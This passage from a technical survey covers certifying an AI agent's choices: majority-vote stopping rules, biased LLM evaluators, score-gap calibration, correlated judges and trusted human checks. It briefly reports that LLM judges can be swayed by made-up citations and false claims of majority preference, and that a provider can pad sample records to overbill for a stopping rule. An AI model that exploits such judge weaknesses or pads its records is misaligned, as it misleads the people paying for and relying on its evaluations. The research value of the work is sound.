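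Checking that every action fits the model removes the benefit of assuming structure. With 10,000 actions and margins of 0.1, the agent has to detect deviations of 0.05. This takes about 530 executions per action, or 5.3 million in total, while the lower bound for certifying the best action without assuming any structure is 1.35 million. The agent can check a random sample instead. If 299 randomly chosen actions all fit the model, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the actions deviate. But up to 99 actions could still deviate, and one of them may be the best.

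Using the structure only to make a shortlist is safer. The agent fits the linear model, picks the ten actions with the highest estimates, and executes those ten again to compare them directly. At margins of 0.1, this comparison needs at least about 2,100 executions. The resulting certificate that one action is the best of the ten holds whether or not the values are linear, but the claim that no action outside the ten is better still depends on the model.

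## Certifying the answer a model gives most often

Sampling can show which answer a model gives most often, but not that an action is the best of everything the model might propose. A rare proposal could always be better, but it can't be the most frequent. Each output also counts for one answer and against all the others, including answers the model hasn't given yet, whereas executing a repair gives evidence about that repair only.

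Many systems sample several outputs from a model and return the most frequent final answer. This method is called *self-consistency* or *majority voting*, although the winner needs only the most votes, not a majority. The usual version draws a fixed number of samples, such as ten, and does not bound the probability that a different answer would win with more samples.

The model from the first section proposes clearing the cache 60% of the time, reverting 25% and pinning 15%, so its vote margin g is 0.35. Suppose the agent doesn't know these shares and wants to certify, at error level δ = 0.05, that clearing the cache is the model's most frequent proposal. The certificate would not show that clearing the cache works.

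### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

CITE, the method of Ota and colleagues, tests one target answer that the agent names before sampling. It measures evidence with *e-processes*, which are easiest to understand as a bettor's wealth. (Ota and colleagues write δ for the vote margin and ε for the error level.)

The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the model will propose clearing the cache more often than reverting. The bettor stakes 40% of the current wealth before each sample. A proposal to clear the cache multiplies the wealth by 1.4, a proposal to revert multiplies it by 0.6, and any other proposal leaves it unchanged. If the first five proposals are clear, clear, revert, clear and pin, the bettor's wealth after each one is 1.4, 1.96, 1.18, 1.65 and 1.65.

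The bettor's expected wealth stays at 1 if the model proposes the two repairs equally often, and falls if it proposes reverting more often. With a stake of λ, a target probability p and a rival probability $p_a$, each sample multiplies the expected wealth by $1+\lambda(p-p_a)$, which is at most 1 whenever the target is no more frequent than the rival. Ville's inequality, from the section on two actions, implies that in this case the wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. If the wealth reaches 20, the agent can therefore reject "reverting is at least as frequent" at the 5% level, however often it has checked.

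The wealth grows fastest when the stake is $(p-p_a)/(p+p_a)$, about 0.41 here. The agent doesn't know this number, so it uses the method of mixtures described earlier, splitting the starting money among bettors with different stakes and adding up their wealth.

### CITE step by step

Three things could lead to a false certificate, and CITE allows each a probability of δ/3. Every bettor therefore has to reach 3/δ = 60 instead of 20. Suppose the agent has drawn 60 proposals, of which 36 are to clear the cache, 15 to revert and 9 to pin.

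1. The agent checks the bet against the runner-up, reverting. With a stake of 0.4, the wealth is $1.4^{36}\times 0.6^{15}\approx 86$, which is above 60.
2. It computes a lower bound on the target's probability. For each candidate value q, another bettor wagers that the target's probability exceeds q. With a stake of 1, the wealth is multiplied by 2 − q when the target appears and by 1 − q when it doesn't. At q = 0.40 the wealth is about 106, so the agent can rule that value out. At q = 0.41 it is about 56, so the agent can't. The lower bound is just under 0.41.
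3. It computes an upper bound on the probability of any single answer that hasn't appeared. This bound is the smallest u for which $(1-u)^t/u\le\delta/3$, where t is the number of samples. For t = 60 it is about 0.10.

CITE certifies the target as soon as the wealth in step 1 is at least 60 and the lower bound in step 2 exceeds the upper bound in step 3. Both conditions hold here, so the agent can stop. If it had split its starting money equally among stakes of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, its wealth after 60 proposals would be about 24, and it would typically need about 75 proposals before it could stop.

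To see why the rule is valid, suppose the certificate is false, so some rival is at least as likely as the target. If the model has already given that rival, the rival's count is no higher than the runner-up's. A bettor against the rival would therefore have at least as much money as the bettor against the runner-up, and so would have reached 60 in a fair or unfavorable game. This has probability at most δ/3. If the model hasn't given the rival yet, the upper bound on the rival's probability is below the lower bound on the target's. The rival can then be at least as likely as the target only if one of the bounds is wrong, and each is wrong with probability at most δ/3.

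This argument doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. The first case concerns one fixed rival, so the agent doesn't have to divide δ among all rivals. The bound on unseen answers covers infinitely many of them, but each one's error allowance is proportional to its probability. The chance that an answer with probability u is still unseen after t samples is $(1-u)^t$, and the bound excludes the answer only once this chance is below u·δ/3. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the allowances add up to δ/3, and the agent can compute the bound without knowing any of the probabilities.

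The agent has to choose its target independently of the samples that test it. If it doesn't know what to expect, it can draw a few samples to find a likely leader, then test that leader using only fresh samples. If it picks the wrong leader, at least 95% of CITE runs will never stop, so the agent also needs a limit on the number of samples. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a version that tests whichever answer currently leads can also avoid depending on the number of answers.

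### What the certificate costs

For a target with probability p and vote margin g, Ota and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/g)}{g^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)+\ln(1/p)}{p}.$$

They also prove that, for every p up to 1/2 and every g below p, any valid rule needs on the order of

$$\ln(1/\delta)\left(\frac{p}{g^2}+\frac1p\right)$$

samples in the worst case. The two bounds agree up to logarithms unless p is very small. In that case the first term of the upper bound is too large by a factor of about 1/p, and nobody has yet closed the difference.

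The lower bound comes from applying the change-of-measure argument to two alternative problems. In the first, the target and its closest rival each have the average of their two probabilities. For shares of 60% and 25%, each sample supplies about 0.074 units of evidence against this alternative, so any rule that always stops eventually needs at least 40 samples on average. In the second, the target has half its apparent probability and an answer the model hasn't given yet has the other half. Ruling this out takes at least ln(1/δ)/(p ln 2) samples, which is about 7 when p = 0.6 and 86 when p = 0.05. In simulations, CITE met its condition on unseen answers after between 14/p and 20/p samples, regardless of the margin.

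The factor p in the first term means that a given vote margin is easier to certify when both answers are rare, because small counts fluctuate less. At δ = 0.05, separating 50.5% from 49.5% takes at least 60,000 samples, but separating 5% from 4% takes at least about 5,400.

### Other stopping rules

The *Martingale Majority Certificate*, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan published in 2025, tracks whichever answer currently leads, so the agent doesn't need to name a target. In its simplest version, one test compares the leader with the runner-up and another compares it with all remaining answers combined. The second test requires much more than being the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives one answer 25% of the time, another 10%, and spreads the remaining 65% over hundreds of others. The leader is far ahead of every other answer but well below 65%, so the rule certifies it with probability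 at most δ, however many samples the agent draws. The theoretical minimum for certifying a fixed target as the most frequent answer is only about 90 samples.

Ota and colleagues also argue that the published proof doesn't fully cover a leader that changes while evidence accumulates. Their repair keeps separate wealth for every combination of leader and rivals, so the overhead again depends on the number of observed answers. This criticism comes from a competitor, and in their own simulations the original method's rate of false certificates never exceeded 1.4%, well within the 5% allowed.

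The PPR-1v1 rule also needs no target, but it needs to know the number K of possible answers. As Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, describe it, the rule stops when

$$\frac{(1/2)^{s_1+s_2}}{\int_0^1 q^{s_1}(1-q)^{s_2}\,dq}\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{K-1},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the counts of the two most frequent answers. The left side measures how well an even split between the two explains their counts, compared with the average over all possible splits. It is one divided by a bettor's wealth, so the rule works much like the first step of CITE. The factor K − 1 divides the error level among the leader's possible rivals.

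The simplest certified rule uses only the observed frequencies. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, proves that an agent may stop after k samples once the leader's frequency exceeds the runner-up's by more than $3\eta_k$, where

$$\eta_k=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2k(k+1)/\delta\big)}{2k}}.$$

The factor of 3 allows the leader's frequency to be off by $\eta_k$ and the rival's by $2\eta_k$. This rule works for any number of answers. But with δ = 0.05 it can't stop before 53 samples, even if all of them agree, because $3\eta_k$ is greater than 1 until then and two frequencies can differ by at most 1.

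The table compares these rules at δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number of samples at which the expected counts reach each rule's threshold, except in the first row, where it gives a minimum for the average number of samples. The CITE row uses the five stakes above for the runner-up and a stake of 1 for the lower bound.

| Rule | Samples needed if all agree | Samples at shares of 60%, 25% and 15% |
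|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for a target named in advance | 5 | 40 |
| CITE | 9 | 75 |
| PPR-1v1, 3 possible answers | 9 | 76 |
| PPR-1v1, 1,000 possible answers | 19 | 165 |
| Frequency rule | 53 | 607 |

PPR-1v1 needs only about twice as many samples for 1,000 possible answers as for three, because its threshold grows logarithmically with the number of answers. CITE's advantage is therefore greatest when the agent can't put a limit on that number. The frequency rule needs eight times as many samples as CITE, mainly because it allows for the largest possible fluctuations in every frequency and divides its error level among all sample sizes.

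Some popular rules stop sooner but do not certify the answer. The ASC rule, which Qiu and colleagues also describe, stops when the approximate posterior probability that the leading answer is the model's most frequent one reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 95%, it stops if the first four samples agree. If two answers are almost equally frequent, all four samples will give the slightly less frequent one about 6% of the time, so the error probability already exceeds 5% at the first point where the rule can stop, and later checks increase it further.

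### Savings and failures in experiments

Ota and colleagues tested CITE on Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b with three sets of questions. On ER-REASON, a set of emergency-room triage decisions, Qwen3-30B's answers were highly concentrated, and CITE certified the most frequent answer in at least 98% of runs, after an average of about 12 samples. A fixed-sample test corrected for multiple comparisons certified it in only 11.1% of runs, even with 256 samples or more.

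Certification was harder on olympiad-level science questions, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem. With up to 1,024 samples, CITE certified about twice as often as the Martingale Majority Certificate. In a simulation designed to resemble language-model answers, CITE certified 54% of cases within 256 samples and 93% within 512, while the Martingale Majority Certificate certified at most 0.2%, even with 2,048. All the methods rarely certified an answer when the top two were nearly tied or the answers were very spread out.

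These numbers are large compared with the 5 to 20 samples that many systems draw. Mouzouni tried the frequency rule with a budget of 20 samples per question, and it never stopped early. An uncertified shortcut, which can stop after nine samples, used about ten on average, so it saved nothing over drawing ten. Mouzouni concludes that certified stopping saves no samples at typical budgets.

This conclusion is correct for the frequency rule but too strong for better ones. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all ten samples for 88.6% of the test questions. PPR-1v1 with four possible answers stops after ten samples that agree, so it would have saved about 44% of the samples from a budget of 20 but none from a budget of ten. No valid rule at δ = 0.05 could save more than half of a ten-sample budget, because four samples are too few to certify an answer.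 An answer with exactly half the model's probability comes up four times in a row 6.25% of the time, which exceeds the 5% error limit.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, design a rule for small budgets. After some initial samples, it either waits for a run of identical answers and stops early, spends the rest of the budget on a vote, or refuses to answer. Its certified mode requires a known cap on the number of answers and, with N samples left, allows a vote only if

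$$(\bar K-1)\,e^{-N\hat g^2/2}\le\delta,$$

where $\bar K$ is the cap and $\hat g$ is a cautious estimate of the vote margin. With a cap of ten answers and eight samples left, no margin satisfies this condition, not even 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their certified mode is out of reach at practical budgets, and their language-model experiments use an uncertified one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, that mode drew 22.3% fewer samples than always drawing eight, but it declined to answer 18.8% of the questions.

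A published stopping rule also doesn't protect customers who pay for each sample. Qiu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can wait until the rule is met, generate another answer, and insert it before the last one. If the rule still isn't met at the inserted answer, the longer record makes every sample look necessary. The trick works best on hard questions, where the top two answers are close.

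### When the most frequent answer is wrong

The certificate is most useful when the model's most frequent answer is usually correct. When that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the winning answer less likely to be correct. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one wrong answer 40% of the time, and many other answers the rest of the time. A single sample is correct 30% of the time. The most common answer among 100 samples is correct about 11% of the time, and the most common among 1,000 is correct about once in 10,000 times.

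Mouzouni proves the general version. If the correct answer is the model's most frequent one, even without a majority, the probability that it loses a vote falls exponentially with the number of samples. If a wrong answer is the most frequent, the probability that the correct one wins tends to zero as the number of samples grows, even if the model gives the correct answer often.

A model's most frequent answer to a hard question is often wrong. Li and Long (2026) found in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that wrong answers outvoted correct ones on more than a quarter of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, for both gpt-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

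In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) compared the accuracy of a single sample with that of a 64-sample vote on each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Bahuguna set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and confirmed the effect on 151 questions not used to form them.

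Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The percentages of harmed questions count even small decreases. A question that the model answers correctly 5% of the time can lose only 5 points, while one that it answers correctly 40% of the time can gain 60 if the correct answer is its most frequent one. The final accuracies of 37% and 31% imply that the models' most frequent answer was wrong on roughly two thirds of the questions, which explains most of the harm. A stronger model's most frequent answer would be wrong less often, so these percentages don't carry over to current frontier models.

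Strong agreement among a model's samples doesn't reliably identify the questions where voting is safe. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight samples, accepted the most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise used a 64-sample vote. The rule used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama, with almost no change in accuracy, but it didn't avoid the harmful votes. On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and only 28.6% for Llama, which was lower than on the questions where Llama's samples agreed least. A rule like CITE certifies answers soonest on these high-agreement questions.

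Mouzouni's figures for GPT-4.1 support the same conclusion. On MMLU, the most frequent of ten answers was wrong for 20.2% of the test questions, but the ten answers differed on only 11.4%. At least 8.8% of all questions therefore had ten identical wrong answers. PPR-1v1 would have certified all the unanimous questions at an error level of 5%, yet at least about one in ten of the certified answers would have been wrong. This would not violate the guarantee, because those wrong answers may well be the model's most probable answers.

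Ota and colleagues extend CITE to votes weighted by the model's confidence. Each sample has a weight between 0 and 1, and the certificate identifies the answer with the highest total weight in the long run. Weighting improves their bound only if it increases the margin. Weights that average 0.5 and are unrelated to the answers halve the margin, which makes the bound's main term four times as large.

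At least for Qwen, confidence is a poor guide to which of the model's answers to a question is correct. Bahuguna measured confidence by comparing the probability of the letter the model chose with that of the next-best letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the model's most common answer, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next-best one. The model's reasoning has already determined the letter before the model writes it. Within a question, correct samples were no more likely than wrong ones to show very high confidence (estimated difference −1.4 percentage points, 95% interval −5.0 to 2.2).

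The winner also depends on which answers the agent treats as the same. If a model writes the correct answer as "42" 25% of the time and as "42.0" another 25%, a wrong answer with 30% of the votes wins until the agent merges the two forms. Mouzouni points out that merging can replace a wrong favorite with a correct one in this way. The agent has to choose its merging rule before it counts the votes, since a rule chosen afterward could favor whichever answer the agent prefers.

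### Checking votes against labeled questions

Unlabeled votes can't show how often the favorite answer is correct, so both Mouzouni and Li and Long add questions with known answers.

For each labeled question, Mouzouni's method draws ten answers, ranks them by frequency, and records the rank of the first acceptable answer. With 500 labeled questions and an error level of 10%, it takes the 451st smallest of these ranks, because 0.9 × 501 rounds up to 451. If this rank is M, the method returns the M most frequent answers to each new question. If the new questions come from the same source as the labeled ones, the returned set has at least a 90% probability of containing an acceptable answer or a flag meaning "none of the sampled answers".

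On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer was correct for 474 of the 500 labeled questions, so M was 1 and that answer alone was enough. On MMLU it was correct for about 418, so M was 2. When all ten samples agree, there is no second answer, and the flag takes its place. The flag therefore appeared on 88.6% of the test questions, including many that the model had answered correctly, so the guarantee is nearly useless for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. The estimated accuracy of the most frequent answer is more informative. It was 94.6% on GSM8K and 83.4% on MMLU, with 95% lower bounds of 92.9% and 80.6%.

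Li and Long address a different problem, which arises when developers try many prompts and sample sizes on the same labeled questions and report the best. Across 25 configurations of gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, an ordinary 95% upper bound on the winner's error rate was too low in 22.5% of random splits of the data. Their certificate remains valid however the developers choose a configuration and whenever they stop collecting labels. Before they see any data, the developers give each configuration a a prior weight P(a). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate R of every configuration then satisfies, for every number n of labeled questions,

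$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat R,R)\ \le\ \frac{\ln\big(1/P(a)\big)+\ln\big(2\sqrt n\,n(n+1)/\delta\big)}{n},$$

where $\hat R$ is the observed error rate. With four sample sizes of equal weight and 659 labeled questions, the choice among the four adds only 1.4 to a numerator of about 21. The selected configuration had an error rate of 3.9% on held-out questions, and the certificate guaranteed at most 10.9%.

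Both methods describe the average over a population of questions. An agent can combine such a result with CITE to say that the model gives a particular answer most often, and that its most frequent answers are correct at least 80% of the time on questions of this kind. The agent can't say that this particular answer is at least 80% likely to be correct, because the question may be one of the harder ones.

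The coding agent gets each label by executing a repair. Suppose it collects 500 past build failures from the same source as its future ones and executes the model's most frequent proposal once for each. If 300 succeed, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the most frequent proposal succeeds at least 54.5% of the time. This takes about as many executions as the minimum for certifying one margin of 0.10, but the result applies to every later failure from that source. The result doesn't show that the most frequent proposal is better than the model's second choice, because the agent never executed the second choice.

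## Biased evaluators: margins that more samples cannot resolve

Executing an action gives a result the agent can trust, but it is often too slow. A search that considers hundreds of possible steps can't finish the task from each one, and some results, such as the quality of a reply to a customer, have no automatic test. Agents therefore often ask a model to score the candidates. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses example costs of $0.01 for a model's score and $0.20 for a human review.

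Averaging removes the random scatter in an evaluator's scores but not its bias. In the invented example from the first section, pinning scored 70 on average, reverting 82 and clearing the cache 74, while their true values on the same scale were 60, 50 and 30. The evaluator therefore overrates reverting by 32 points, however many scores the agent averages.

### Where the 4L comes from

If the bias is at most L, Qian and colleagues show, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average of n scores is within u(n) + L of an action's value, for all K candidates and every n at once, where

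$$u(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\ln\big(\pi^2n^2K/(3\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

and σ measures the random noise in one score.

The agent eliminates a candidate when its interval lies below another candidate's by more than the tolerance ε. Suppose each candidate has n scores. Each interval extends u(n) + L in both directions, so the observed lead has to exceed 2u(n) + 2L + ε. The observed lead can also be smaller than the true margin Δ, because the evaluator may underrate the best action by L and overrate its rival by L. Including noise, the lead could be as small as Δ − 2L − 2u(n). Elimination is therefore guaranteed once

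$$4u(n)<\Delta-4L-\varepsilon.$$

Half of the 4L comes from the wider intervals, and the other half from the bias itself. The number of scores needed grows roughly as 1/(Δ − 4L − ε)².

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with σ = 10, L = 5, ε = 0 and δ = 0.05. Pinning is 30 points better than clearing the cache, but only 30 − 4L = 10 of those points count toward the certificate. Certifying that pinning is better therefore takes about 576 scores per repair, compared with 47 if the evaluator were unbiased. Pinning is only 10 points better than reverting, which is less than 4L = 20, so no number of scores guarantees a certificate for that comparison. If L is 25 or more, 4L is at least 100, so no margin on this scale is large enough.

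The table shows what the analysis implies for two actions, with L = 5 and a tolerance of 2 in the example column.

| Margin | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ε | up to 2 | Either action is acceptable |
| From ε to 2L | 2 to 10 | Identifying the better action can be impossible |
| From 2L to 4L + ε | 10 to 22 | Identification is not ruled out, but the certificate is not guaranteed |
| Above 4L + ε | above 22 | A finite number of scores is enough |

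An evaluator's bias can make it impossible to identify the better repair, however many samples the agent takes. Suppose pinning is worth 60 and reverting 50, but the evaluator underrates pinning by 5 and overrates reverting by 5. Both then average 55. They would also both average 55 if the values and biases were swapped. Because the scores look the same in both cases, no procedure can name the right repair more than half the time in both.

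Qian and colleagues leave open what an agent can do when the margin is between 2L and 4L + ε, because their lower bound compares only problems with the same margin. That depends on what the agent already knows about the margin. Suppose L is 5, the values are 60 and 45, and the scores average 55 and 50. The better action always has the higher average when the margin exceeds 2L, so an agent that knew the margin was above 10 could pick the action with the higher average. An agent without that knowledge can't certify either action, because values of 50 and 55 could produce the same averages.

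A simulation by Qian and colleagues also shows that an agent can pick the best candidate without being able to certify it. With 20 candidates, a margin of 1 and worst-case biases of 0.4, their rule had eliminated no candidates after 5,000 scores per candidate, but the probability of selecting the best one was still 1.00.

Only differences in bias affect a comparison, so an evaluator that overrates every action by 30 points still ranks them correctly. In the build example, the biases are 10, 32 and 44 points. Subtracting a common shift of 27 leaves biases of at most 17, so L can be 17 instead of 44. Pinning's margin of 30 over clearing the cache still can't be certified, because it is smaller than 2L = 34. But once the noise has averaged out, the action with the top score is at most 34 points worse than the best.

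### Sixteen scores and the same wrong order

Qian and colleagues measured persistent bias on the traveling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They solved 24 maps of 50 cities exactly, so they knew the optimal next city at every point. The model Ministral-3-14B then scored eight candidate cities at each of 183 points, up to 16 times per candidate. Qian and colleagues call each set of eight candidates a *frontier*. At 87 *conflict* frontiers, the optimal next city was not the nearest one. The other 96 were controls, spread evenly along the route.

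At the conflict frontiers, averaging 16 scores per candidate instead of using one reduced the optimal city's distance from the top score from 20.5 to 12.3 points, but its average rank stayed at 5.11 out of eight. With 16 scores, keeping the top four candidates removed the optimal city at 64.4% of conflict frontiers, and keeping the top six removed it at 39.1%. When the search kept four candidates, it removed the optimal city at one or more conflict frontiers on every one of the 24 maps.

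A random order would give the optimal city an average rank of 4.5 and remove it 50% of the time when keeping four cities and 25% when keeping six. The model did worse than chance at the conflict frontiers and about as well as chance at the control frontiers, where the average rank was 4.58 and the removal rates were 52.1% and 24.0%. The removal rates may overstate the harm, since another city can lead to a route that is almost as short.

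### Calibrating a score gap

An agent can't learn L from scores alone, since it needs trusted results to compare them with. Qian and colleagues' practical method, PAC-CF, doesn't estimate L either. It uses tasks with verified outcomes to find how far below the top score a useful candidate can fall:

1. Run the search without PAC-CF on 60 tasks, scoring every candidate four times.
2. After each search ends, use a verifier to find which candidates could still lead to a solution.
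3. At every frontier with such a candidate, subtract the best score among these candidates from the highest score overall. Record the largest difference for each task.
4. Sort the 60 differences and take the 58th smallest as the threshold, because 0.95 × 61 rounds up to 58.

On new tasks, the search discards a candidate only if it scores below the leader by more than this threshold. In the Game of 24 example from the first section, the only step that could still reach 24 scored 76, six points below the leader. The thresholds for that game were between 20 and 50 points, depending on the search method, so the search would keep this step.

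This is *conformal calibration*, which Mouzouni applied to the ranks of answers. If new tasks come from the same source and the search runs as it did during calibration, then with probability at least 95% the threshold keeps a solvable candidate at every frontier that has one. The guarantee covers only tasks in which the search reaches such a frontier, and it doesn't identify the best candidate.

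However, once the threshold discards a candidate, the search explores others instead and may reach frontiers that it would never have reached during calibration, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Even so, with a limit of 100 requests per task, at least one solvable candidate remained at every inspected frontier in 461 of 473 Game of 24 runs and in 494 of 495 runs of Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle.

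PAC-CF reduced requests by a modest 6.1% to 9.5% and tokens by 6.8% to 10.3% across these two domains and a set of tool-use tasks, with five search methods and limits of 100 to 500 requests. Average performance rose by 1.1 points at the 100-request limit (95% interval 0.3 to 1.9) and by 0.2 points at the 500-request limit, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. On the Game of 24, success fell by 1.8 points at 500 requests. One search method, ToolTree, accounted for much of the average gain, and without it average performance fell by 0.9 points at 500 requests.

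A threshold wide enough to keep useful candidates also keeps many useless ones. When Qian and colleagues used Ministral-3-14B as the evaluator, the thresholds reached as high as 90 out of 100. Lowering the target from 95% to 90% saved more requests, but at the highest limit it also reduced success on Blocksworld by 7.8 points. Changing the evaluator, search method or type of task requires recalibrating the thresholds.

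### How large are judges' errors?

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models which of two responses was better, then swapped the order and asked again. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed 32%. The measured bias from irrelevant padding was about 13% for the MiniMax models and 55% for Qwen3-1.7B.

An agent can largely remove the effect of position by randomizing the candidates' order or using both orders, which turns a fixed bias into noise that averages out. Qian and colleagues present the candidates in forward and reverse order. Reordering doesn't remove a preference for length, confident wording or attractive formatting, because those features belong to the candidate itself.

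*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 12 such influences, including made-up citations and claims that most people preferred the worse response. The share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 10.2% for Claude-3.7-Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge. All the judges are from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current models.

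Some of these changes are probably random. For Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 384 verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 went from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which is much clearer evidence of bias.

### Why a jury has fewer votes than members

Asking several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

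$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the same factor by which correlated executions increased the variance of an average. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2, a jury of any size has at most five effective votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by prompting each of five open-weight models in two ways. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges, even though they come from different companies.

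Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven families. This makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could raise that to only about 2.6. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. People also disagree about many of these questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, although Kohli's adjustment for difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall.

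Sampling one judge repeatedly adds even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Going from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A test that treats correlated votes as independent will certify a winner too readily. Hossain and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses on samples of 100 pairs, with ten votes on each pair. On one category of questions, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

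The average correlation doesn't always reveal the problem. In another test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where a group of position-biased judges already supported the rejected response, which made the majority wrong on nearly all of them. As the share of reversed pairs rose to 20%, the correlation among votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0.

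All these figures are averages over many questions. When an agent chooses between two particular repairs, any error that its judges share acts as a fixed bias. A larger jury averages out the judges' individual errors but not the shared one, so L has to cover it.

### Adding a few trusted checks

Ao and colleagues prove that scores alone can't identify the best option if their bias is unrestricted. For any procedure that never checks a result, there are two problems with identical scores and different best options, so the procedure is wrong at least half the time on one of them. Their remedy is to score every run and check some of them. If F is a run's score and Y its trusted result, both between 0 and 1, the estimated value of an option after N runs is

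$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left[F_t+\frac{A_t}{\pi_t}\,(Y_t-F_t)\right],$$

where $A_t$ is 1 if the agent checks run t and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_t$ is the probability with which it decided to check. The second term estimates the judge's average bias and removes it.

Dividing by $\pi_t$ lets the agent concentrate its checks on doubtful cases without distorting the estimate. Suppose half of all runs get low scores and succeed 20% of the time, and the other half get high scores and succeed 80% of the time, so the true success rate is 50%. If the agent checks every low-scoring run and a tenth of the high-scoring ones, the checked runs succeed only about 25% of the time. Counting each checked high-scoring run ten times restores the 50%. The agent has to choose which runs to check at random, and each run's probability of being checked must be known and greater than zero.

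*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests a related method with deliberately poor judges. In separate simulations, the judges' scores were shifted upward, their errors had a correlation of 0.82, or all the judges failed together on 8% of cases. The guarantee held each time because it depends on the random checks, so poor judges only increase the number of checks needed.

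The better the scores predict individual results, the fewer trusted checks the agent needs. When scores are plentiful, the number of checks is roughly proportional to the average of (Y − F)², where Y is the trusted result and F is the score. Without scores, it is proportional to the variance of Y, which is 0.25 when an option succeeds half the time. In that case, if the average squared difference is 0.10, the agent needs about 40% as many checks as it would without scores.

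In the build case, this method doesn't reduce the number of executions needed if the evaluator scores each repair before it runs, because every execution of a repair then has the same score. The method helps only if the score varies with the result, as it could if the evaluator read the log halfway through each run. It is better suited to comparing whole agents over many different tasks, where some tasks are visibly going better than others.

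Even a good judge can only partly replace trusted data. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the trusted data needed by more than half. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares using human labels directly with using the same number to calibrate a judge. Even with unlimited judge scores, calibration gives the more precise estimate only for some combinations of judge accuracy and success rate.

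A March 2026 version of the paper by Ao and colleagues reports a test on customer-support tickets. Their algorithm picked the best option in all 40 trials, though that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7%. It also reduced the cost of human checks by about 90%. In simulations, concentrating checks where the judge was least reliable cut total cost by about half compared with checking uniformly.

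The anytime-valid intervals in the November version need far more trusted checks because they allow for the largest correction that could occur, which grows as the minimum checking probability shrinks. If the agent checks a tenth of its runs at random, these intervals require about 40 times as many trusted checks as the same kind of interval without a judge. Ao and colleagues call allowing for the largest correction conservative. Intervals that adapt to the observed variance could restore much of the reduction in trusted checks that a judge makes possible.

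The November version also shows how one check can inform several comparisons. If two systems sort the same support ticket, a single human label can grade both, but it distinguishes between them only when their answers differ. The agent can therefore use most of its checks on tickets where the systems disagree. Executing a repair, however, tests only that repair. In a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, trusted scores can eventually run out, and *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) adapts the approach to this case by sampling questions without replacement.

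### Comparing actions in pairs

A judge that is too strict one day and too lenient the next may still be able to say which of two results is better. In the *dueling bandit* problem, the agent learns only from such comparisons. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best Arm Identification via Dueling Feedback*, assume that one action beats every other in more than half of their duels. This action is called the *Condorcet winner*. If all duels cost the same, their lower bound on the expected number of duels is

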